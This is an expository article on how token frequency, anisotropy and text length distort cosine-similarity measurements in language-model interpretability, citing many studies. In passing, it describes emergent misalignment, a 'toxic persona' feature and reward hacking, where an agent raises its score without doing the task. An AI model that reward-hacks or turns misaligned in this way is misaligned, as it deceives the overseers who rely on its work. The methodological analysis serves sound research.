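# How token frequency and vector length distort similarity measurements in language model interpretability

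## Vectors, similarity and what researchers infer from them

Interpretability research tries to explain which of the numbers inside a language model represent which ideas, and how those numbers lead to the model's answers. The numbers form long lists, called vectors, and researchers usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. They use it to decide whether two concepts are related inside a model, what to call a newly found feature, and whether flattery and false agreement, for example, are one behavior or two. Two things can change a cosine for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Some words are much more common than others, and a word's frequency affects the vectors a model learns for it. The vectors are also concentrated in some directions, with almost none in others.

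### Tokens, hidden states and normalisation

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) puts the vocabulary of the BERT models, an early family from Google, at roughly 30,000 to 50,000 tokens. For each token, the model has an embedding vector, a fixed list of d numbers learned in training. The width d is 768 in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 8,192 in Meta's LLaMA-2 70B.

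The model passes each token's embedding vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes how each block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding vector. The value of this sum for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by taking the inner product of the hidden state with that token's unembedding vector, which is also fixed. The token with the highest score is the most probable next output. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, while many later models learn two separate sets.

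Most current models rescale the hidden state before it enters a block, and again before the unembedding. The common method, RMSNorm, computes

RMSNorm(x) = √d · (x / ‖x‖) ⊙ g

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and g is a list of learned multipliers, one per coordinate. A hidden state twice as long as another, pointing the same way, gives the same result. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, checked how far the output depends on each property by taking random pairs of tokens and swapping either the directions or the lengths of their activations at one layer. Swapping directions disturbed the model's predictions 219 times as much, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. That is a decent reason to compare hidden states by direction. Length still has some effect, since the residual stream itself keeps it, and an update of a given size turns a long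 hidden state less than a short one.

### Measuring similarity

To get the inner product of two vectors u and v, multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of its inner product with itself. Cosine similarity divides the inner product by both norms:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The vectors u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) have an inner product of 12 + 12 = 24, and each has norm 5. Their cosine is therefore 24/25 = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. Making v ten times longer, (40, 30), raises the inner product to 240 and the norm of v to 50, but the cosine is still 0.96. If v is (−4, 3) instead, the inner product and cosine are both zero, and the vectors are perpendicular, or orthogonal. A cosine of −1 means that two vectors point in opposite directions.

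Cosine similarity compares two vectors at a time, but the distortions come from the whole set they belong to. Two quantities describe this set, its mean and its covariance. The mean, μ, is the average vector, an offset shared by all the vectors. The covariance, Σ, is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over all vectors x in the set. It is a d × d matrix that records how much the vectors vary around the mean in each direction. The variance along any unit vector a is aᵀΣa.

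Cosine similarity would be easy to interpret if a model's vectors had zero mean and equal variance in every direction. Vectors in real models have neither property. This unequal use of directions is called anisotropy, and the term covers two conditions that can occur separately. The vectors may have a large nonzero mean, which gives even unrelated vectors high cosines because they all point in a similar direction. Or most of their variance may lie in a few directions.

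Luisto computed the cosine of every pair of embedding vectors in thirteen models. The average was 0.27 in GPT-2, 0.44 in one version of BERT and 0.53 in DistilBERT, but only 0.02 in one version of RoBERTa. Cosines near −1 were very rare. A shared offset would produce the same numbers without any similarity of meaning, though Luisto considers the possibility that the models represent any two words as rather similar. Because Luisto pooled common and rare tokens, the figures show anisotropy but not whether frequency contributes to it.

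### Directions that stand for concepts

Researchers also construct vectors, hoping each one captures a concept such as truth or refusal. The simplest kind of concept direction is a difference of means. Researchers run the model on texts that show the concept and on texts that show its opposite, average the hidden states of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Stories to Features* for 1,036 pairs of concepts relevant to AI safety, with 1,000 machine-written stories for each side of a pair. One pair contrasts genuine pursuit of a goal with reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task.

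A probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on hidden states, and its weights form a vector that they can compare with other vectors. Probe weights need different corrections from a difference of means, because the weights score hidden states while a difference of means is a displacement between them. Researchers add a steering vector v to the hidden state h while the model writes, giving h + αv, to push the model's behaviour one way or the other. Often v is a difference of means.

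A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds directions without labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. According to Zhang and colleagues, the set typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has coordinates. Each feature has a decoder direction, the vector it contributes to the sum.

### Three inferences from a cosine

The first inference is that two vectors with a high cosine share a meaning or a mechanism. Giordani (2025), for example, writes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that high similarity "implies that the same internal direction governs alignment behavior". The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model harmful on unrelated questions. In a prominent example, Soligo and colleagues compared models misaligned by different training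 sets, extracted a difference of means from each, and found cosines mostly above 0.8. They concluded that the models converge on one misalignment direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute how general this convergence is. In one Olmo model, they found an average cosine of 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code.

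Researchers also apply the same inference to large sets of vectors. Scherbakov and colleagues linked each of their vectors to its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, then sorted the resulting network into 30 groups and named them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024), a study of SAE features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers looked for interesting features by inspecting the neighbours of features they already knew.

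Researchers also often name a feature by its nearest tokens. They use the logit lens, multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix as if it were a final hidden state, and list the tokens that score highest. If the list begins with "Food" and "food", they call the feature the food feature. The logit lens ranks tokens by inner product, so the norm of a token's unembedding vector affects its rank. Some researchers rank by cosine instead.

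In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and looked for the ones that control emergent misalignment. They called the strongest the "toxic persona". Its top tokens include "killing", "attackers", "executions" and "assault", which fit the name, but also unrelated ones such as "/car", "allot" and "freeing". They had better evidence for the name than this list, because the texts that activated the feature most were largely the speech of morally questionable characters, and steering along its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned. The name of the next feature in their ranking, "sarcastic advice", would be hard to guess from its top tokens, which include "align", "preferably", "mission" and "cycles".

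Sometimes an interpretation depends more heavily on the tokens. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) applies the logit lens to a steering vector from a model fine-tuned to behave safely, and many of the top ten tokens are words for caution, in English and other languages. The paper then sorts the lists for ten layers by hand, judging which tokens relate to risk or safety, and finds the vectors interpretable in many layers. Counting tokens this way assumes that they reach the top of the list because of what they mean.

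Finally, researchers take a cosine near zero as a sign that two concepts are independent, and many such claims rest on the cosine alone. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user, and separated agreeing with a user's false claim from praising the user. The cosine between the praise and agreement directions was below 0.2 at every layer, which they took to suggest that the model encodes the two along different axes. They warned that geometry alone does not show functional independence, so they also tested it by steering the model. Adding the praise vector increased praise and left agreement nearly unchanged, and steering along the agreement direction was similarly selective.

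A low cosine can also come from noise. Scherbakov and colleagues computed the same concept direction twice, from separate batches of stories. With eight stories a side, the two versions had a typical cosine of 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 a side the figure rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, and with 500 to about 0.99.

### What counts as near zero

Researchers usually judge a cosine similarity by comparing it with the cosine between two random directions. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector, which has length 1. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is zero and its standard deviation is 1/√d.

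*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates that the cosine similarity between random directions in 384 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.051, or about 2.9 degrees either side of a right angle. In 768 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.036, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three standard deviations, 0.108, as its threshold for significance. In 8,192 dimensions the standard deviation is only 0.011, so almost any two random directions are very nearly perpendicular.

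By this measure, GPT-2's average cosine of 0.27 between embedding vectors is more than seven standard deviations above chance. A cosine of 0.2, the upper limit that Vennemeyer and colleagues reported for praise, would be more than six standard deviations above zero in any model with more than 1,000 coordinates. Two vectors can therefore be nearly orthogonal in the ordinary sense and still be much more similar than chance would predict.

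The calculation assumes that every direction is equally likely, which anisotropy rules out. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives two chance levels for the open model OLMo-3-7B. The chance cosine is 0.012 if all directions are equally likely, while the 95th percentile is 0.070 for random directions that follow the model's own covariance. These figures are not directly comparable, because 0.012 matches the average size of a random cosine at a width of 4,096, where the 95th percentile would be about 0.031. Accounting for the covariance therefore slightly more than doubles the 95th percentile, and a cosine of 0.05 would exceed that threshold only if all directions were assumed equally likely. At the token just before the model's answer begins, the hidden states vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and the 95th percentile rises to 0.41. The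 whole difference comes from anisotropy, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of token frequency.

### Word frequency and a puzzle

The three safety examples don't sort their material by token frequency either. Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the word at rank r in a frequency list occurs about 1/r times as often as the most common word. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed the law exactly, the most common token would make up about 9% of all text, the most common hundred about 46%, and the rarer half of the vocabulary about 6%. Some tokens therefore appear in training thousands of times as often as others. An average that counts each token in the vocabulary once can also differ a lot from an average over running text, which counts "the" every time it appears.

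If token frequency makes some vectors longer than others, it can distort their cosine similarity, even though cosine divides length out, as the example with (40, 30) showed. Normalisation also removes length from the hidden state before each block. But cosine divides out the length of the whole vector, not the lengths of the parts that add up to it, so the same shared offset can dominate one vector and barely tilt another.

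## How token frequency affects the length and position of vectors

Training gives a language model's vectors their lengths and much of their shared offset. The model predicts the next token billions of times, and each prediction moves its vectors slightly. A common token is the right answer in a large share of those predictions, while a rare one may be right only a few dozen times.

### What one prediction does to each vector

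Call the final hidden state h, and the unembedding vector of token i e_i. The softmax function turns the scores e_i · h into probabilities:

p_i = exp(e_i · h) / Σ_j exp(e_j · h)

The loss is −log p_t, where t is the token that really came next. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, start from its gradient for an output vector:

∂L/∂e_i = −(δ_it − p_i) h

Here δ_it is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. Training moves each vector against its gradient, so the correct token's vector moves toward h in proportion to 1 − p_t, and every other token's vector moves away from h in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose the next word is "tea", and the model gave "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.3 and "yttrium" 0.1. Their vectors move by +0.4h, −0.3h and −0.1h, times the learning rate.

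An unembedding vector gets a gradient at every prediction, but it moves toward a hidden state only when its token is the correct next token. An embedding vector gets a gradient only when its token occurs in the text the model reads. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding vectors, the embedding vector of a token that almost never occurs therefore stays close to its random starting values, apart from any shrinkage from weight decay. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for both, so they receive both kinds of gradient.

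In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) analysed a token that is never the correct next token. Training only pushes its vector away from hidden states. If the hidden states lay evenly around the origin, these pushes would largely cancel. But if some direction has a negative inner product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling however far the vector moves in that direction. Gao and colleagues proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region containing them all, excludes the origin. They argue that layer normalisation, which adds a learned bias to every hidden state, makes this almost certain in practice.

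The proof for a rare token splits the training text into sentences that contain the token and sentences that don't. In the second group, which is nearly all of the text, the token behaves like one that never occurs. Under certain conditions, the squared distance between the best vectors for a rare token and an absent one is therefore at most 4εB / (α − ε(α + β)). Here ε is the share of sentences with the token, α is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss on the other sentences, and β and B limit how sharply the loss on the token's own sentences can bend downward and how large it can get. This bound shrinks as ε does. Two rare tokens are missing from nearly the same sentences, so their vectors end up near each other whatever the tokens mean.

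### The optimiser moves the mean

This argument has a gap. The push on a rare token is proportional to p_i, so it weakens as the vector moves away and the probability falls. The three moves in the "tea" example also add up to zero, as they always do, because the probabilities add up to 1. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk point out that plain gradient descent, which multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, therefore cannot move the mean of the output vectors. It can drive rare tokens one way only by driving common tokens the other way.

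Most language models train with a different optimiser, Adam, which divides each step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that for token vectors this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency (a linear fit gave an average R² of 0.85). A token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore moves about 100 times as far for the same gradient. If "yttrium" is that much rarer than "tea" and "coffee", its step of −0.1h becomes −10h on their scale, and nothing cancels it. Most of the vocabulary is rare, so the mean token vector moves too.

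They tested this by training pairs of models with 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters on the same data. One model in each pair used standard Adam, and the other used their variant, Coupled Adam, which averages the squared gradients over the whole vocabulary so that every token gets the same step size. In the smaller models, the mean vector was 63% to 82% as long as the average token vector with standard Adam, and 1% to 3% as long with Coupled Adam. In the larger models, it was 40% to 45% as long with standard Adam and 3% to 14% with Coupled Adam. They suspect that the remaining offset comes from using one set of vectors for input and output, but they did not test this.

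This is strong evidence about one way that token frequency could produce a shared offset. However, it does not directly test the effect of frequency, because only the step sizes changed while token frequencies stayed the same.

### Frequency as a readable direction

A model that knew nothing about the context would do best to predict each token at its overall frequency, f_i. Suppose that every hidden state contains the same component b, which adds e_i · b to the score of token i in every context. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, b alone reproduces the frequencies if

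e_i · b = log f_i + c

where c is the same for all tokens. Log frequency is then a linear function of the output vector, and anyone can read it off along b.

Real models come close to this. *GPT2 is unigram-ist*, a blog post, uses Stanford's reproductions of GPT-2 to look for a single vector that gives the true token frequencies after the unembedding matrix and softmax. In the medium-sized model, the mismatch (measured as KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions) was 7.78 before training, 0.21 after 100 training steps and 0.08 after 400,000, so frequency is among the first things the matrix encodes. The fit fails for the rarest tokens. It overestimates their frequency, and their vectors clump together, much as Gao and colleagues' argument predicts.

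In 20 models with 10 million to 70 billion parameters, token positions along one direction in the embedding or unembedding space typically have a correlation of about 0.9 with log token frequency. To find this direction, one splits the vectors into principal components, regresses each component on log frequency, and combines the components that show a significant relation. A fit with hundreds of free coordinates will produce some correlation by chance, but for a full regression in GPT-2 small the chance level is only about √(768/50,257), or 0.12. The highest correlation came from a tiny character-level model trained on Shakespeare's works, where a close fit is easy because such a model has only about 65 different characters, fewer than its vectors have coordinates.

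Common tokens also tend to be short, and many are grammatical words, so a correlation of 0.9 does not prove that the direction encodes only frequency. Steering gives some causal evidence. Adding the direction to the final hidden state of GPT-2 small changed its top prediction from " Paris" to the more common " London", and subtracting it changed the prediction to the rarer " Cologne". Pushing the output to the extremes of frequency required multiplying the direction by more than 1,000, while 100 or less can be enough for other features.

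### Why the sign of the relation changes

Are common tokens' vectors longer or shorter than those of rare tokens? It depends on the kind of vector.

Hidden states tend to be longer for more frequent words, at least after averaging. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting* (Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala, 2023) averaged BERT's last-layer hidden states over all of a word's contexts and compared the norm of the average with the word's log frequency. The norm grew roughly linearly with log frequency, with a correlation of 0.375 for 997,425 ordinary words and 0.170 for 1,466 stop words such as "the" and "of". Both correlations are weak, since log frequency accounts for only about 14% of the variance in the first group and 3% in the second. BERT has only about 30,000 tokens, so if the million words are all distinct, most consist of several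 tokens and the result is about word frequency rather than token frequency.

The squared norm of an average equals the average squared norm minus the total variance around the average, so an average of hidden states can be long because the states are long or because they vary little. The measurement does not separate these two causes, or establish that frequency itself is responsible for the difference in length.

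In GPT-2 small, less frequent tokens tend to have longer unembedding vectors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compared each vector's norm with its inner product with β, the bias that the final normalisation adds to every hidden state and a concrete case of the component b. Longer vectors had more negative products, and tokens with more negative products tend to be less probable in any context. Many of the longest vectors belonged to rare tokens, including glitch tokens, which are odd strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" that hardly occur in the training data. Some glitch tokens, however, had short vectors.

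Part of that relation arises because the inner product scales with the vector's norm. The average cosine with β is −0.225, so a longer vector will usually have a more negative product even if its angle is unrelated to frequency. But subtracting the mean vector brings the average cosine to 0.001, and the relation was then only slightly weaker. Yamagiwa and colleagues used a token's position in the vocabulary list as a stand-in for frequency instead of counting tokens in GPT-2's own training data. This is reasonable because later positions generally mean rarer tokens, with a rank correlation of −0.725 in nine billion tokens of similar text.

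Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk managed to reverse the sign:

| Vectors | Setting | Correlation of norm with frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden states, BERT | Ordinary words, log frequency | 0.375 | Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues |
| Average hidden states, BERT | Stop words, log frequency | 0.170 | Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues |
| Token vectors, 125 million to 2.6 billion parameters | Standard Adam, raw frequency | −0.41 to −0.66 | Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk |
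| The same | Coupled Adam, raw frequency | 0.69 to 0.87 | Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk |
| The same, 125 million parameters only | Plain gradient descent with momentum, raw frequency | 0.71 to 0.76 | Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk |

The equation for the log-frequency direction suggests how the relation between norm and frequency can reverse. It leaves c free, because adding the same constant to every score does not change a softmax. Under Zipf's law with 50,000 tokens, the natural logarithm of frequency falls by 10.8 from the most common token to the rarest, but most tokens are rare, so the average over the vocabulary is only 1.0 above the bottom. If training holds the mean near zero, the most common token is 9.8 units from the origin on one side and the rarest is 1.0 on the other, so common tokens have longer vectors. If Adam shifts the mean toward the rare end, common tokens can end up near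 the origin and rare ones far from it, even though the differences between tokens are the same.

This explanation fits the table, but it covers length along only one direction, and the experiment did not test it separately. It does not apply to the averaged BERT vectors, which are outputs of the whole network rather than weights that an optimiser adjusts. There is no reason to expect the relationship between frequency and length to have the same sign for them. A researcher who corrects for length therefore has to check whether frequent tokens have longer or shorter vectors in the set being studied.

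### The dispute over what causes anisotropy

Researchers disagree about how far frequency explains anisotropy beyond the shared offset in token vectors, especially in hidden states.

Gao and colleagues found that almost any two word embeddings in their English–German translation model had a positive cosine, but the vectors from Word2Vec, an older method that also learns word vectors from text, lay all around the origin. Word2Vec's training text also follows Zipf's law, so skewed word frequencies do not shift the vectors away from the origin under every training method.

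*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case that token frequency affects hidden states. An outlier dimension is a coordinate in which a model's normalisation weights are unusually large in layer after layer. BERT-base has two, numbers 308 and 381, which together involve just 48 parameters out of 110 million. Setting those 48 to zero cut the model's accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Removing two random dimensions had no effect. In some layers, the size of the hidden state in each outlier dimension correlated with token frequency far more strongly than in random dimensions. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers for dimension 381 and in the early layers for 308.

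They then changed the token frequencies themselves, which is rare in this literature. They trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights. They trained the first on text with a separator token after every sentence, the second on text with about a tenth as many separators, and the third on text in which random rare tokens replaced many common ones. Removing the worst outlier dimension lowered accuracy on MNLI by about 13 points in the first model and only about 2 in the third.

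This experiment comes closest to isolating token frequency, but the paper's title claims more than it can support, for three reasons. First, random replacement also wrecks the grammar of the text, and the third model was worse to begin with, as Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge. Second, removing the outlier dimension from the second model, which saw far fewer separators, lowered accuracy by 32 points, when the theory predicted a drop of less than 13. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with a single outlier dimension relies on it more, which is possible but was not part of the prediction. Third, they measured lost accuracy rather than cosines or the spread of variance.

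Anisotropy also appears in models that do not read words. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) measured the average cosine between random pairs of hidden states in character, byte, speech and image models. All the character and byte models had high averages in at least one layer. This is limited evidence against token frequency as the cause, since some letters are also more common than others. But every speech model had an average of at least 0.2 in every layer, and most of the image Transformers had high averages in at least one layer, although two had low averages throughout. Most convolutional image networks, which do not use attention, had low averages.

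Godey and colleagues also tested a Transformer block with random weights. The cosine similarities between its outputs were slightly higher than those between its inputs. Token frequency cannot explain this increase, because the block had not been trained on any data.

Godey and colleagues propose that attention is responsible. An attention head computes a query vector for each token and a key vector for each token it might attend to, then passes their inner products through a softmax. To focus sharply on a few tokens, a head needs some products to be much larger than others. As a BERT model trained, its average query and average key came to point in the same or opposite directions, their inner product grew in magnitude, and attention became sharper. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. The explanation also needs another step, because the product of the average query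 and average key is the same for every token a head might attend to, and adding a constant to every input doesn't change a softmax's output. Only the differences between keys along the average query can sharpen attention.

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, offer as a counterexample the larger models in the Pythia family, an open series of language models. These models are isotropic even though they are Transformers with self-attention and learn from ordinary text. They trace this to the final layer normalisation, which they found training adjusts toward isotropy. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer also credit the separate input and output vectors. That would fit the gradient argument, because with separate vectors the softmax gradient never reaches the input embeddings directly.

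Pythia uses attention and was trained on text with the usual skewed word frequencies, so this counterexample shows that neither is enough to make a model anisotropic. The results from speech models and untrained blocks show that skewed word frequencies are not necessary either. Frequency is one cause among several, and the evidence for it is much stronger for token vectors than for hidden states.

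Frequency has a less direct role in the most recent argument. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) measured how far each token's embedding vector moved from its own average position over the later checkpoints of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, common tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In the two EuroBERT models, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1.

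They model the vectors for related meanings as lying near a curved surface. A small enough patch of such a surface looks flat, and a common token covers only a small patch. The extra weight that training gives to strongly curved directions is proportional to a quantity η, which goes to zero as the vectors concentrate around their centres. The curvature then has little effect, and training strengthens the few directions that lie flat along the surface. In support, they found that directions extracted from activations captured an unusually large share of the gradient, and of its anisotropy, compared with control directions.

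The last result describes the direction of gradients and holds whether or not frequency caused that direction. The −0.5 correlation also has a simpler explanation. Adam gives rare tokens larger steps for the same gradient, so their vectors should move more even if no curved surface exists. Training the same models with Coupled Adam would help distinguish the two explanations. If the correlation holds in the larger Pythia models that Machina and Mercer found isotropic, frequency can affect how vectors move without making the whole set anisotropic. Bernas and colleagues studied Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

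### Large norms with other causes

Some of the longest vectors in a language model are long because of their token's position. In many models, a few coordinates of the first token's hidden state are thousands of times larger than is typical, whatever that token is. Researchers call these values massive activations, and they occur together with attention sinks. An attention head's weights over the available tokens must add up to 1, so even when no token is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere. In many heads it goes to the first token, whose huge, nearly constant hidden state makes it a reliable target.

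Massive activations can be mistaken for a frequency effect. In some models they also occur at an early full stop or line break, which are among the most common tokens. A plot of norm against frequency would then show long hidden states for common tokens, even though a full stop later in the text has a hidden state of ordinary length. Comparing the same token at different positions separates the two causes. Leaving out the first position also helps, because a few massive activations can dominate the mean and covariance of thousands of hidden states.

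BERT's separator token is extremely common, and many attention heads focus on it. When Puccetti and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero, this focus disappeared from the attention patterns they plotted. They leave open whether the separator matters because it is frequent or because of its special role.

Outlier dimensions have other possible causes. Kovaleva and colleagues, who first isolated them in *BERT Busters* (2021), attribute them to large scaling factors and biases that occur in the same coordinate throughout the model. Luo and colleagues traced similar values to positional embeddings, the vectors that encode a token's position in the text. Puccetti and colleagues think that both frequency and position may play a part, since the two outlier dimensions in BERT behave so differently from layer to layer. Word frequency cannot explain the two outlier dimensions they also found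 in a Vision Transformer, which has no vocabulary of words. Removing both cut the model's accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a test with 100 kinds of image.

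## How cosine similarity misreads vectors with a shared component

To see how a shared offset distorts cosine similarity, split each vector in a set into the offset m and the vector's own content, which is perpendicular to m. Two vectors are then x = m + u and y = m + v. The products of m with u and v are zero, so

cos(x, y) = (M² + abc) / √((M² + a²)(M² + b²))

Here M is the length of the offset, a and b are the lengths of u and v, and c is the cosine between u and v, which is usually what a researcher wants to know. If u and v have the same length, the formula reduces to a weighted average of 1 and c, with weights M² and a². The measured cosine therefore gets closer to 1 as u and v get shorter, whatever the value of c.

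Suppose the shared offset has length 10. Two vectors with unrelated contents of length 2 have a cosine of 100/104, or 0.96. Two vectors with contents of length 10 that have a cosine of 0.8 with each other have an overall cosine of (100 + 80)/200, or 0.90. The unrelated pair therefore scores higher than the related one. Subtracting the offset (centring) leaves cosines of 0 and 0.8, so the related pair scores higher.

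Token frequency can distort cosine similarity in this way. Common tokens will look less alike than rare ones if their content is longer, and more alike if it is shorter. A difference in content length has the same effect whatever causes it, so the distortion alone is not evidence that frequency is the cause.

Centring, which subtracts the mean from each vector, can distort comparisons because vectors differ in their component along the mean, and the mean depends on which vectors a researcher averages. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, describe a case in which centring reversed a real result. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, writers who saw a story idea from an AI produced stories that were more alike than those of writers who worked alone. Liu and Shu re-encoded the 293 stories with three models. Raw cosine showed the effect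 in all three, but after centring all three showed the opposite. Two thirds of the mean came from the AI-assisted stories, so those stories lay close to it and subtracting it left only short vectors. Cosine then rescaled these to unit length, which magnified their noise. Squared distance from the group's centre, which involves no rescaling, recovered the effect.

### Why longer texts look more alike

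To compare whole sentences or programs, researchers often average the hidden states of all the tokens, which is called mean pooling. This leaves the offset m unchanged, because every token shares it. The contents of n independent tokens point in different directions and partly cancel, so their average is shorter by a factor of √n.

Suppose every token vector is the sum of a shared offset of length 10 and content of length 20. Two unrelated tokens then have an expected cosine of 100/500, or 0.20. Averaging over four tokens shrinks the content to 10, so two unrelated four-token texts have an expected cosine of 0.50. Averaging over a hundred tokens shrinks the content to 2 and raises the expected cosine to 0.96.

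Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the general formula for two unrelated texts of p and q tokens:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/p)(1 + ρ/q))

where ρ is the squared length of one token's content divided by the squared length of the offset (4 in the example). The effect is largest for offsets of middling size. With no offset, unrelated texts score about 0 at any length, and with a huge one they score nearly 1 at any length.

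Mitra and Kumar applied this to a claim that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. They ran Python, Java, JavaScript and Go solutions to 164 programming problems through four models from the CodeLlama and Qwen families. For each problem, they measured how much more similar the other solutions were to the Python one than to each other. The ratio of the shortest token count to the longest explained 52% to 75% of the variance in this measure. Syntactic complexity and the share of tokens in common explained almost none of the remaining variance.

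They conclude that Python looks central because its programs are short, but their own formula implies that short programs should make Python look less central than it is. A short text keeps more content relative to its offset, so its cosines with other texts should be lower. With ρ = 4, a 50-token Python program and an unrelated 100-token Java program would have a cosine of 0.944, while unrelated Java and Go programs of 100 tokens each would have a cosine of 0.962. The regression fits the formula, since Python looked more central where the lengths were more equal.

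As a remedy, they propose centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole tables of hidden states without averaging them first. In CodeLlama-7B, length and the two other predictors explained 72% of the variance in cosine similarity but only 13% of the variance in CKA. For translated sentences in Mistral-7B, length explained 23% of the variance in cosine similarity for English and French and 33% for English and German, but less than 1% of the variance in CKA.

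This remedy may not work. The CKA formula in the paper omits the centring step, and without it a large shared offset pushes the score towards 1 for any two texts. If the code follows the formula, the omission could explain the CKA of 0.9997 between English and French, which Mitra and Kumar read as real convergence. CKA also did poorly in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026), where it had no association across 21 models with how well a model fine-tuned on English data performed in other languages.

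Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, found the length problem independently. They took solutions in 11 programming languages, with average lengths from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust, and ranked the languages by their average cosine similarity with English descriptions of the problems. In some layers this was almost a ranking by code length, with an absolute correlation of up to 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. In StarEncoder, the absolute correlation never exceeded 0.23. After centring the vectors and keeping only programs of 200 to 800 characters, they found no single language at the centre of the others. English descriptions were closest to high-level scripting languages.

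Programs in different languages differ in more than length, so a better test uses the same texts at different lengths. Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, a model trained to compare sentences, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, also trained to compare sentences, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

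The rise in DeBERTa is smaller than the formula predicts. A cosine of 0.904 corresponds to content about a third as long as the offset. Fifteen times as many words should shrink the content by a factor of √15, or about 3.9, but the cosine of 0.968 corresponds to a factor of only 1.8. This is probably because the words of a comment share a topic and attention mixes information between their hidden states, so the words are not independent and less of the content cancels.

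The offset also varies with comment length. After Liu and Shu subtracted the overall mean, the average cosine was 0.337 for comments of ten words, 0.026 for forty and 0.321 for 150. Very short and very long comments lie in separate regions away from the mean, so subtracting one vector cannot centre them all.

An effect of this size can produce a false finding. An earlier study by Liu concluded that conservatives' comments on one Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, relative to their earlier trend, while liberals' comments on another changed much less. The conservatives' average comment had shrunk from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and month, they reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

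None of these experiments varied token frequency. They show the combined effect of text length and anisotropy.

### When a few coordinates dominate

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term, u_i v_i / (‖u‖‖v‖), for each coordinate, so a coordinate with very large values can outweigh all the others. In the last layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one coordinate has an average value of 180. The other 767 have a standard deviation of 0.77, so the vector they form typically has a length of about 21.

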